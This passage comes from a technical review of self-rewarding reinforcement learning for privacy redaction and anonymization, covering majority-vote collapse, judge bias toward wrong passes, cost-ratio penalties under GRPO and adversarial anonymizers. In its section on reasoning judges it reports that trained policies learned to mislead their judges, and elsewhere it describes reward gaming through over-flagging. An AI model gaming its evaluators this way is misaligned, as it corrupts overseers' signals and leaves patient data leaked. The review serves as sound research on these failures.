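Ding's two-answer model fits redaction better than mathematics, because every span has the same two possible answers, "leave in" and "mask". But Ding mostly analyzes problems split evenly between the two answers, and most spans are harmless. Suppose 90% of spans are harmless and the policy leaves them in 95% of the time, while it leaves in the 10% that are sensitive only 30% of the time. For a sensitive span, $F$ is −0.084, which favors masking, but the average over all spans is +0.030, which favors leaving text in. At the start of training, the shared push toward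 leaving text in outweighs a sensitive span's own push toward masking once $N\lambda^2$ exceeds about 2.8. With an arbitrary $\lambda$ of 0.1, that takes only 280 spans, which a few long documents can contain. Nobody has tested this on a redactor, but the calculation suggests that voting span by span could gradually teach a fairly good redactor to stop masking.

#### What keeps training stable

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse, and each has a drawback for redaction.

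They could stop training at the right moment by checking accuracy on a labeled 1% of DAPO, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test. A clinic could do this too, but it would have to count misses instead of measuring overall accuracy.

Another option was to take the majority answers from the original model once and use them as fixed labels. This was stable and worked about as well. Fixed labels can't drift, but they keep every mistake in the original model's majority answers.

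The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers could pick without labels by choosing those with the strongest majorities. In redaction, this would discard the spans on which the samples disagree, which might be sensitive, since at a high cost ratio even one vote in eight for masking justifies masking. A patient number that all samples leave unmasked would count as easy and stay in the training data with the wrong label.

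Small datasets raise a similar concern. He et al. trained a model on 40 competition problems that also served as its test, and its accuracy improved without collapsing. They also saw gains on other problems after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. These results might lead a clinic to consider training on one small batch of files before redacting that batch, but wrong answers on those files would be leaks.

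He et al. define the *Model Collapse Step* as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the self-given rewards match the true ones. It ranged from 34 for OLMo-2-7B to 383 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Models that lasted longer also gained more from later training on true answers. On a competition test, OLMo gained 0.4 points and Qwen gained 17.1. The researchers say that this indicator needs no labels, although they define reward accuracy by comparison with the true answers. It may help a developer choose a base model, but it is useless as an alarm for misses because more than 99% of the rewards are wrong by then.

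### Drift toward wrong passes

Errors in a self-given reward can also grow and lean in one direction. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes these errors with three measures. (Tan, Lin and colleagues, who studied calibration, are a different group.) Let $r$ be the reward an output receives, $r^*$ the reward it deserves, and $\tilde r$ the reward the policy's own samples alone would give it.

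| Measure | Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | average of $\lvert r-r^*\rvert$ | how wrong the rewards are |
| Coupling | 1 minus the average of $\lvert r-\tilde r\rvert$ | how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion |
| Skew | under-reward divided by over-reward, minus the ratio expected from evenly spread errors | whether the errors favor bad outputs (negative) or penalize good ones (positive) |

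Majority voting can be especially noisy in redaction because each span has only two possible answers, so a wrong majority reverses every reward. If six of eight redactions leave a patient number in and two mask it, all eight rewards for that span are wrong. In a mathematics problem, wrong answers can differ from each other. If four of eight samples agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and three give other wrong answers, five rewards are wrong, but the last three samples correctly get nothing.

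A softer vote, which rewards each answer with its share of the samples, lowers the noise in this example from 1 to 0.75. This makes no difference under standard GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group, so rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 lead to the same update as rewards of 1 and 0.

#### Varying the errors separately

To find out which errors do the most harm, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers. They started from the true rewards and added errors, varying one measure at a time.

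More noise slowed training and lowered final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. At the same noise level, results were worse when more of the errors were over-rewards, which correspond to wrong passes. Under-reward and over-reward both weaken the push toward correct answers, but over-reward also pushes the policy toward wrong ones. Strong coupling helped when the majority was right and did harm when the majority was wrong.

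The group then found that in real self-rewarding methods, noise built up during training and drifted toward over-reward. A judging prompt was less tightly coupled to the policy overall than majority voting, but its coupling could remain high on wrong answers. For redaction, coupling is worse on wrong answers than on right ones, because the wrong answers are the outputs with misses.

#### Rewards from an ensemble

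Their remedy replaces the single policy with an ensemble, by default of two. Both policies answer each question eight times, and the method combines their answers into one vote. When the combined vote is confident, the majority answer gets nearly all the credit. When it isn't, less common answers also get some. The method uses disagreement to decide how many samples of each answer to train on. Each policy trains on its own share of the questions, which keeps the two different. At the end, the developers merge the policies' weights into one model.

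The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight samples correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Judging prompt | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The paper reports that the ensemble performs 6.2% better than the best earlier method and 3.6% worse than training on true answers. These are relative figures, and the absolute differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

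The second row is the most worrying for redaction, because the judging prompt is the only one of these rewards that can state what counts as sensitive, and it cut accuracy to about half of what the model had before training. The last column shows that every self-rewarding method, including the ensemble, reduced the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right. A redactor whose attempts became less varied in this way would also stop producing the occasional vote for masking that could flag a doubtful span.

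The ensemble helps only where its members disagree. When its majority answer was wrong, about half of the reward was still wrong, even after the method filtered the samples. Merging also requires both policies to have the same architecture, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Why wrong passes set a ceiling

The difference between wrong passes and wrong fails is easiest to see when a system writes many outputs and keeps one that its judge accepts. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyze this procedure, known as best-of-N. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are sound and $a$ the wrong-pass rate. If the judge never rejects a sound output, it accepts a share $p$ of sound outputs and a share $(1-p)a$ of flawed ones. With enough attempts, the system almost always finds an output that the judge accepts, and the probability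 that this output is sound approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}.$$

Further attempts can't raise it above this ceiling, because the judge can't tell the outputs that it accepts apart.

The judge that graded 1,000 redactions passed 12 of the 20 that had a miss. So $p$ is 0.98 and $a$ is 0.6, which makes the ceiling 0.98/0.992, or 98.8%. About 1.2% of the redactions the clinic keeps will contain a leak, whether it generates 50 versions of a document or 5,000.

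If a judge never passes a leak but rejects half of the sound redactions, each attempt has a 49% chance of acceptance, and the chance that the judge rejects eight attempts in a row is about 0.5%. The clinic needs more attempts, but every redaction the judge accepts is sound.

Wrong fails are harmless in this way only if there are no wrong passes. If a judge accepts 12 leaking redactions and all 980 sound ones, 1.2% of the accepted redactions leak. If it also wrongly fails half of the sound ones, that share doubles to 2.4%.

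Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to train a better judge of individual reasoning steps. On one benchmark, their method, PRISM, cut the wrong-pass rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the wrong-fail rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. A small model trained with the new judge solved 42.5% of the school math problems in GSM8K, up from 31.2% with the old one, but did slightly worse on two harder tests.

#### Does the ceiling apply to training?

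The formula assumes a fixed share of sound outputs, but reinforcement learning changes that share. If a judge's errors are random, a sound output earns $1-b$ on average, where $b$ is the wrong-fail rate, and a flawed one earns $a$. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, notes that the learning signal is proportional to the difference, $1-a-b$. In the first example this is 0.4, so training is weaker but still favors sound redactions. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also finds that noisy rewards mostly slow training as long as this difference is positive. Even then, a high rate of wrong passes often does more damage than a high rate of wrong fails.

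Random errors are the favorable case, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that real checkers make persistent errors on particular tasks. If a judge treats every patient number as harmless, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on those items, so the difference is −1 and training pushes the model toward leaks at full strength.

A checker's initial error rate can also be a poor predictor of training results. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic wrong passes drove the overall wrong-pass rate close to 100% during training. One faulty checker started with a lower wrong-pass rate than another but led to worse results, because its errors all pushed the policy in the same direction.

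One way to use the asymmetry is to trust a judge's rejections more than its approvals. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that nearly everything a self-judge rejected was wrong, but so was a substantial share of what it accepted. The paper therefore proposes treating accepted outputs as unverified. In redaction, trusting a rejection makes sense when the judge points to a visible name, but less so when it objects to masking, since it may have failed to recognize that the text needed masking.

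### Filtering the training tasks

All of these remedies change the reward or the judge. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of training tasks matters more. In their setup, a single model writes short Python programs and then predicts what they print. Their strict filter admits a program only if it runs successfully and prints the same output on two runs. The reward for a prediction depends either on the true output or on agreement among 16 attempts.

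| Reward for predictions | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy in a toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | strict | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | strict | 67% | 60–63% |
| True output | none | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | none | below 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding true outputs. Without it, even rewarding true outputs didn't help on Python, because the model filled its training data with programs whose output changed each time they were executed. The toy language doesn't allow such programs, so performance with the true-output reward stayed close to its starting level there. The claim that no reward is sufficient without the filter therefore holds only for the Python task.

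Even a small error rate in the filter caused damage that the usual tests missed. When the researchers admitted 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved. At 40%, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.4%, while the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level. A redactor's average score could likewise hide a collapse in how well it redacts patient numbers.

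Redaction has no equivalent of running a program twice, except on synthetic documents with planted names. Dropping every document with ambiguous items would exclude many of the difficult cases. Even the strict filter may only delay the problem, because the runs lasted at most 700 steps and He and colleagues' most stable settings took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

### Judges that reason

An obvious alternative is to use a more capable judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on general requests using judges of different sizes, some of which reasoned before giving a score. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied these judges' training data and served as the reference judge.

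When the judges didn't reason, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did detailed grading criteria written by the reference judge.

With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose as well, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the highest-scoring policies had learned to mislead judges, including the reference judge. Outputs from one 8-billion-parameter policy also misled GPT-4.1, which rated them above a much stronger model's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark.

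Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet they led to very different policies. A second model's rising scores therefore don't prove that a clinic's redactor is improving, so someone has to read the redactions.

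### Which of these tasks resemble redaction?

| Task | How researchers can check an output | Resemblance to redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | compare one short answer with the known one | weak; there are many possible wrong answers, and few problems share the same one |
| Predicting what a program prints | run the program | weak, although programs with varying output are a little like items that people disagree about |
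| One-sentence news summaries | compare the wording with a reference, which is only a rough guide | moderate; a grade has to cover a whole text |
| Safe answers to risky requests | ask a stronger model | closest; most outputs are acceptable, and one harmful passage can spoil an otherwise good answer |

Zhu and colleagues' safety experiment is the most relevant of these, and it is somewhat encouraging because self-rewarding improved the model when its initial verdicts were accurate enough. But the judge in that experiment only has to recognize a harmful passage, whereas a redaction judge first has to find the missed item.

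In He and colleagues' self-judging experiment, at the other extreme, the model's true performance kept rising throughout. The model judged its own solutions to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Simonds and colleagues also used, and its verdicts became less accurate around step 200, then recovered. As with Simonds and colleagues' integrals, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so this result is weak evidence about redaction.

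The design of the reward also affects which failure is most likely. Voting on each span gives the redactor clear-cut decisions, but exposes it to the shared bias toward leaving everything in. Grading the whole document avoids the vote, but requires a vaguer judgment, closer to grading the summaries on which Africa and Ting saw the most inflation.

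## Giving misses a heavier penalty in the reward

A developer who wants a redactor to avoid misses can penalize them more heavily in the reward, for example by subtracting 100 points for a leaked patient number and 1 for a needless removal. This helps when the labels come from people or an exact check. It can fail completely when the model judges its own output, and GRPO can cancel the 100-to-1 ratio even when every label is correct.

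### Unequal penalties with true labels

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, has costs much like those of redaction. A user can release a harmless program that was blocked by mistake, but often can't recover encrypted files. Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026), in *SA-DRL*, trained small neural networks to classify 2,000 Windows programs, half of them ransomware, from records of what each program did when it ran. They compared two rewards:

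| Outcome | Equal penalties | Unequal penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | +1 | +1 |
| Missed ransomware | −1 | −2 |
| False alarm | −1 | −0.5 |

By the paper's own calculation, the second reward makes a miss twice as bad as a false alarm. The penalty for a miss is four times as large, but either error also forfeits the point for a correct decision, so a miss loses 3 points in total and a false alarm 1.5. The ratio of 2 lowers the decision threshold from 50% to 33%.

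In the configuration the researchers selected for its low miss rate, changing only the reward cut the miss rate from 1.4% to 0.8% and raised the false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 0.9%. This means six fewer misses and two more false alarms per 1,000 programs of each kind. The abstract presents this 43% reduction in misses as an average over all configurations, but the pooled results show a 26% reduction, from 3.0% to 2.2%. With another random seed, the same algorithm had five fewer misses and eleven more false alarms, which is slightly worse overall if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, but far better if a miss is 100 times as bad.

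The same kind of reward can be used to train language models. *SemanticShield* (2025) used GRPO to train a detector of fake user profiles in recommender systems, and the reward penalized missed attacks more than false alarms.

Even training with true labels may not prevent misses on kinds of items that are absent from the training data. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide which security alerts in a simulated company could be closed. After supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. GRPO with true labels raised that rate in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%, whereas a second round of supervised training lowered it to 13%.

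### Combining privacy with retained text

Systems that rewrite text usually need a reward for what they keep as well as a penalty for what they leak. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Erase Private Knowledge from Multi-Documents for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built Eraser4RAG, a small model that removes private facts from documents before another model uses them to answer questions. A fact here is a relation, such as "James Cook took part in the Seven Years' War". The researchers chose the private facts at random and gave the model lists of what to remove and what to keep, so the labels didn't depend on the model's judgment. The reward was

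$$k_{\text{public}}\cdot e^{-w\,k_{\text{private}}},$$

where $k_{\text{public}}$ and $k_{\text{private}}$ are the shares of public and private facts still in the text. The weight $w$ rose from 20 to 40 during training. If one of ten private facts remains, the reward shrinks to 14% of its value at the start of training and to 2% at the end.

If one of a hundred private facts remains, though, the reward at the highest weight is still 67% of its full value. A leak counts for less in a document with more private facts. That is a poor fit for redaction, because exposing one patient does just as much harm when the file also mentions 99 others.

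The researchers tested the model on difficult documents in which a public fact and a private fact involve the same person, place or thing. The ranges cover four sets of questions.

| Method | Private facts left in | Public facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser4RAG | 11–15% | 44–48% |
| GPT-4o with lists for each document | 16–19% | 43–48% |
| Masking every named entity | 2–5% | 2–5% |

Eraser4RAG leaked less private information than GPT-4o and kept at least as much harmless text, but even with this steep penalty it left more than a tenth of the private facts in place. An automatic extraction model counted these facts, so some may be measurement errors. Without $k_{\text{public}}$ in the reward, the model removed too much harmless text.

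Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, use a stricter rule. Their rewriter removes unnecessary personal details from a question before it goes to an outside model. A peanut allergy belongs in a question about snacks for a hike, for example, but not in one about renaming files. The reward is

$$\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if any unnecessary detail leaks,}\\ \rho^{\alpha}\cdot\min\left(1,\,e^{\,1-\text{length}/\text{target}}\right) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

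where $\rho$ is the share of necessary details kept and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The last factor penalizes rewrites that are longer than a target length.

This rule still implies a ratio between the penalties for a leak and a lost detail, even though it sounds absolute. For example, if a question has four necessary details and $\alpha$ is 0.5, losing one detail lowers the reward from 1 to 0.87, while a leak lowers it from 1 to −1. The penalty for a leak is therefore about 15 times as large. Any further leaks don't lower the reward.

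Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling eight rewrites per question, and then repeated the training, leaving out one main part of the reward each time.

| Reward | General questions with a leak | Necessary medical details kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.0% | 71.0% |
| Without the leak penalty | 49.7% | 83.0% |
| Without the reward for necessary details | 3.3% | 29.9% |

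Without the leak penalty, the model mostly copied the question. Without the reward for necessary details, it wrote almost nothing.

The leak rates in the table come from the same kind of text matching that determined the reward. When GPT-4o-mini checked for leaks instead, including details a reader could infer, it found at least one in 68.4% of the full model's rewrites. It may have counted some details the task required, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a policy trained against one leak detector will tend to score best on that detector.

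### When the judge supplies the labels

In these studies, the labels came from outside the model being trained. In self-rewarding training, the judge determines which items are sensitive and therefore which penalty applies. The following is a derivation, not an experimental result.

Suppose the reward subtracts $R$ for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and consider patient number 70931 from the clinic's phone log. The judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

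| Judge's verdict on 70931 | Penalty for leaving it in | Penalty for masking it |
|---|---|---|
| sensitive | $R$ | 0 |
| harmless | 0 | 1 |

The second row doesn't contain $R$, so if the judge thinks the number is harmless, training favors the leak by one point, whether the ratio is 2 or 2 million. The heavier penalty applies only to items that the judge already recognizes.

In the theoretical model of *Rate or Fate?*, outputs with such leaks would multiply until they dominate. A good average can hide the problem, as in the coding experiments of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Weak tests did not amplify wrong programs overall, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. That reward was concentrated on tasks that an analyst could predict from the code and tests alone.

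Now suppose the judge instead gives a probability $q$ that the item is sensitive, and the reward uses the expected penalties. Leaving the item in costs $qR$ and masking it costs $1-q$, so training favors masking when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

This is the usual threshold rule, but it uses the judge's probability instead of the true probability. A higher ratio can now help. If the judge assigns the patient number a 0.5% chance of being sensitive, any ratio above 199 makes masking it earn more reward than leaving it visible.

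But training will also favor masking everything else that the judge rates at 0.5% or higher. Consider 10,000 spans of which 50 are sensitive, and three judges that all think each span is probably harmless:

- The first gives only verdicts, and calls every span harmless.
- The second rates every span at 0.5%.
- The third rates 1,000 spans at 4%, including 40 of the sensitive ones, and the other 9,000 at 0.11%.

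The second and third are both perfectly calibrated. If the policy learns to do what each judge rewards, the costs in false alarms are as follows:

| Judge | Cost at a ratio of 100 | Cost at a ratio of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.5% for every span | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| 4% or 0.11% | 1,960 | 3,960 |

With the first judge, the policy leaves all 50 sensitive items in the text at both ratios. With the second, it goes from masking nothing to masking everything. Only the third judge lets the policy mask a useful selection, because that judge assigns different small probabilities to fairly safe spans and very safe ones. A heavier penalty can produce a useful selection only if the judge's probabilities already make this distinction.

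Many real judges will fall between these cases because their verdicts vary from run to run. If a judge flags the patient number in 2% of runs, the average penalty for leaving it in is $0.02R$, the same as with a stated probability of 2%. A large enough ratio could therefore make up for how rarely the judge flags the number. But most groups would contain no penalty and a few would contain a very large one, and the way GRPO handles large penalties keeps the higher ratio from having its intended effect.

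### What GRPO does to the ratio

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight redactions of the phone log, seven of them sound and one with the patient number left in. If each sound redaction gets a reward of 0 and the leak gets −10, the average is −1.25 and the standard deviation is 3.31. After normalization, each sound redaction has a value of 0.38 and the leak has −2.65. If the leak gets −100 instead, the average and the standard deviation are also ten times as large, so the normalized values are still 0.38 and −2.65.

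Standardization can cancel the cost ratio altogether. Suppose each document's redactions differ only in whether they mask one number, half of them mask it, and 5% of such numbers are sensitive. With true labels and a cost ratio of 100, masking is better because it costs 0.95 on average, while leaving the number in costs 5. But after standardization, leaving it in scores +1 in the 95% of documents where it is harmless and −1 in the 5% where it is sensitive. The average is +0.90, so training favors leaving the number in. The effective threshold for masking is 50% again, whatever penalty the developer chose.

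When redactions contain several errors, the ratio has an effect, but not quite the intended one. Suppose seven redactions have no misses and between zero and six false alarms, and the eighth has one miss and no false alarms.

| Redaction | Standardized reward at a ratio of 10 | At a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Six false alarms | −0.71 | 0.28 |
| One miss | −2.06 | −2.64 |

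Making the penalty ten times as large discourages the miss only 28% more strongly. The redaction with six needless removals also goes from being discouraged to being encouraged, because the one very low reward lowers the average.

If all eight redactions leave the patient number in, they share the same penalty, and subtracting the average removes it. This will be common for the items that matter most. A policy that masks the number 1% of the time produces at least one masked version in only 8% of groups, so in the other 92% a penalty of any size has no effect on that item. Subtracting the average is still useful because, as *Checking the Checkers* notes, it also removes the reward that a lenient judge's wrong passes add to sound and flawed outputs alike.

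A developer could skip the division by the standard deviation. This restores the ratio, but rare rewards of −100 would probably make training erratic. The developer could instead apply the ratio through the data, much as in Elkan's rebalancing, by training more often on documents with sensitive items. That requires knowing which documents those are, and a self-judge would leave out the ones it fails to recognize.

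A third option is to standardize misses and false alarms separately and apply the weights afterwards. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, recommend this for any reward with several parts. They show that when a developer combines the parts first, the effective weight of each part depends on how much it and the combined reward happen to vary within the group. For redaction, their approach would give output $i$ the value

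$$A_i = -R\,\frac{m_i-\bar m}{\sigma_m} - \frac{f_i-\bar f}{\sigma_f},$$

where $m_i$ and $f_i$ are its numbers of misses and false alarms, the bars denote group averages, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations. A part that doesn't vary within the group contributes nothing. In the example with one number per document, leaving it in now scores $0.95 - 0.05\times 100 = -4.05$ on average, so training favors masking, and the threshold is again $1/(1+R)$. The formula doesn't fix the example with mixed errors, where the redaction with six false alarms still scores above average.

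Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a driving benchmark that combines safety rules with progress and comfort. On ordinary driving scenes, separate standardization scored 0.774 out of 1, a modest gain over the 0.743 they got by combining the parts first. The methods also responded differently to a heavier weight. When they combined the parts first, the policy fell short of its target even with nearly the maximum weight on the rule about staying on drivable surfaces, whereas separate standardization improved compliance within about 1,000 steps.

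### When the policy flags everything

If the heavier penalty does work, the policy may go too far the other way and mask almost everything.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar failure in training judges that compare two answers, write critiques of them and pick the better one. To discourage lucky guesses, the researchers also rewarded critiques that matched the points people had made. They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human points that the judge also raised. The judge learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

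Recall had looked like a good choice before training. On 49 hand-labeled examples, recall over all critiques, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified sound critiques with 94% accuracy, the highest of any method tested. It worked well on critiques written before training, when nothing rewarded the judge for writing too many, but failed once training rewarded high recall.

The researchers switched to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which penalizes irrelevant points. This worked better, but after many more training steps the judge began repeating the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while it picked the better answer less often. The researchers then instructed the model that measured the match to check for repetition first.

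F1 would also discourage a redactor from blacking out a long document in which few items are sensitive, but it ignores the cost ratio. Take a document with 100 sensitive items and two redactors:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost at a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redactor A | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 1,010 |
| Redactor B | 99% | 60% | 0.75 | 166 |

An F1 reward would favor A, which costs six times as much.

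A reward can also cause over-flagging without an explicit penalty for misses. *SEVA* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a source supports a claim. The model could earn reward for naming the type of error and proposing a correction when it labeled a claim unsupported, but it got only a single score when it labeled a claim supported. After GRPO training, it flagged too many claims, with 35.9% false alarms on one benchmark. The paper attributes this to the extra chances to earn reward and suggests normalizing the reward separately for each label. A redaction reward could have the same flaw if it gave credit for choosing the right category for each masked item, because the redactor couldn't earn that credit for spans it left in.

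### Floors, limits and budgets

One remedy is to withhold the privacy reward from any output that falls below a minimum level of usefulness. The text anonymizer in *GRASP* (2026) does this and also limits changes in length. The minimum keeps the redactor from masking everything, but it doesn't discourage needless masking above that level. If a clinic requires the redactor to keep 90% of the harmless text, the redactor can mask the other 10% without penalty.

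Length limits mainly help with rewriting, where a model can delete text or pad it. They do little for redaction, since a black bar takes up as much room as the words it covers. A limit on the share of masked text would suit the clinic better, but a page of patient records may need far more masking than a page of parking information.

A budget for false alarms is more flexible. The clinic decides how many needless removals per page it will accept, say $b$, and training minimizes misses within that limit. Girgis and colleagues use a standard method for such constraints. Applied here, it minimizes

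$$\text{misses} + \lambda\,(\text{false alarms} - b),$$

with both errors counted per page. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it, down to zero at most, when the policy stays below. For any given $\lambda$, the best policy masks a span if its probability of being sensitive exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which corresponds to a cost ratio of $1/\lambda$. The clinic therefore doesn't have to choose the ratio, because training finds one that fits the budget. People may find it easier to agree on ten needless removals per page than on how many black bars a patient's privacy is worth.

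Canale evaluates security systems in the same way, by the share of attacks they catch within a daily limit on false alarms. A system of fixed patterns had the highest recall, catching 73% of attacks, but it raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 a day, it caught 1%. A pipeline that combined several detectors with Gemini 4 caught 61% with 5.8 false alarms a day.

Budgets also seem to train better than all-or-nothing rules. When Girgis and colleagues used the driving benchmark's score as the reward, any serious violation reduced it to zero, and the policy scored 0.612, down from 0.651 before reinforcement learning. With budgets that allowed violations in 1% of scenes, it scored 0.774. If every output in a group breaks a rule, an all-or-nothing reward can't rank the one that came closest to complying above the others. The rule used by Huang and colleagues has the same weakness,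 since a rewrite with one leak scores no better than one with five. This may have done little harm there because at least some of the eight rewrites usually had no leaks.

A budget is only a target, however. The driving policy stayed on drivable surfaces in 92.8% of ordinary scenes, although the target was 99%.

With a self-judge, a budget for false alarms works somewhat better than a cap on misses. If a clinic caps misses directly, at one in 1,000 for example, a judge that labels patient numbers harmless will count no misses among them, and the cap will appear to be met with every patient number still in the text. Under a false-alarm budget, the same judge counts each masked patient number as a false alarm, but as long as the policy stays within its budget, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the penalty for those masks almost disappears. Training then gives the policy no incentive to remove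 those masks or to add more. Once the policy has used up its budget, masking a patient number lowers the reward again, and training favors removing those masks before any that the judge rates as more likely to be necessary.

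## Text anonymizers trained on their own attacks

So far, the closest tests of self-rewarding training on a privacy task come from text anonymizers, which rewrite a text instead of masking parts of it. To grade a rewrite, the model acts as an attacker and tries to guess the author's age, job, home town and so on. If it fails, the rewrite counts as a success. This is stricter than asking a judge whether the text looks safe, because the attacker has to give a specific answer. But the attacker can also fail because it isn't good enough, and then a rewrite that still leaks personal information earns the full reward.

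### Rewriting against an attacker

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, introduced this approach, called adversarial anonymization, without training a model. One of their examples is a comment by someone who walked over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The phrase refers to a performance at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, so a well-informed reader can tell where the commenter lived, even though a tool that looks for names and addresses finds nothing to mask.

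Their method repeats two steps. An attacker model guesses the author's attributes and explains its reasoning, and an anonymizer model then changes the passages that the reasoning relied on. The loop ends when the attacker can't infer anything more or after a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers tested the method on 426 profiles of real Reddit comments and eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them. After five rounds in which GPT-4 both guessed the attributes and rewrote the text to hide them, it inferred 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without seeing any guesses, five rounds protected the attributes less than two rounds with guesses did.

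Measuring success by whether an attack still works also reveals incomplete anonymization. Suppose someone writes "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released" and, a sentence later, "Now I am 25". An anonymizer that removes only one of these statements has a recall of about 50%, but the writer's age is just as easy to infer as before.

However, this method sends the private text to GPT-4, so it has the same problem as using an outside labeling firm. Later systems therefore train a small model that can run on the user's own machine.

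### What the small models take from a teacher

*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) introduces a method called SEAL. SEAL uses SynthPAI, a collection of comments by invented people, with human labels for the same eight attributes.

1. GPT-4o plays attacker, anonymizer and utility judge on the comments for up to three rounds.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learns all three roles by imitating GPT-4o.
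3. DPO trains it on pairs of GPT-4o's rewrites. The preferred rewrite leaks fewer attributes, or the same number with lower confidence, and is at least as useful.

The share of attributes that an outside model could infer from the comments of 25 profiles held out of training fell from 62.5% to 39.1% after one round and 26.3% after three. The DPO stage helped only when the ranking took the attacker's confidence into account. Inference accuracy was 37.9% with confidence included and 46.4% without it, which was no better than imitation alone.

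GPT-4o supplied every preference used to train SEAL, so the training isn't self-rewarding. The small model evaluates its own rewrites only at inference time, when it attacks each one and then revises it.

Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, let the model's own attacks determine part of the reward. A Llama model of the same size first imitates rewrites and attacks by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. In the next stage, GRPO trains it with the reward

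$$0.5\cdot\big(1-[\text{the attacker's guess is correct}]\big)+0.5\cdot\text{utility},$$

where the bracket is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, and utility measures similarity to the original text. The attacker is the model as it was after the imitation stage. To tell whether a guess is correct, though, the algorithm needs the true label, so the reward is only partly self-given.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO added very little to imitation. On 200 test texts, imitation raised the share of protected attributes from 52.5% to 62.6%. GRPO then raised it to 63.7%, a further gain of 1.1 points that could easily be chance. Without the imitation stage, GRPO was unstable and reached only 53.2%.

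Part of the reason may be that Shao and colleagues sampled only two rewrites per text. With two, GRPO's standardization gives the better rewrite a fixed positive value and the worse one a fixed negative value, no matter how close their rewards are. If the attacker guesses correctly on both, the rewrite closer to the original gets the positive value, so training pushes the model to change less.

| System | What the teacher supplies | Source of the training signal after imitation |
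|---|---|---|
| Adversarial anonymization | GPT-4 does the work itself | none; there is no training |
| SEAL | GPT-4o's rewrites, attacks and utility grades | GPT-4o's preferences |
| AgentStealth | DeepSeek-V3's rewrites and attacks | the model's own attacks, checked against labels |
| GRASP | the same GPT-4o data as SEAL | a frozen copy's attacks and utility grades |

### GRASP's reward

*GRASP* (August 2026) is the only one of these systems whose reward comes entirely from the model's own judgments. It repeats SEAL's imitation stage, then uses GRPO instead of DPO, sampling eight rewrites of each text. A frozen copy of the imitation-trained model attacks each rewrite and grades its usefulness.

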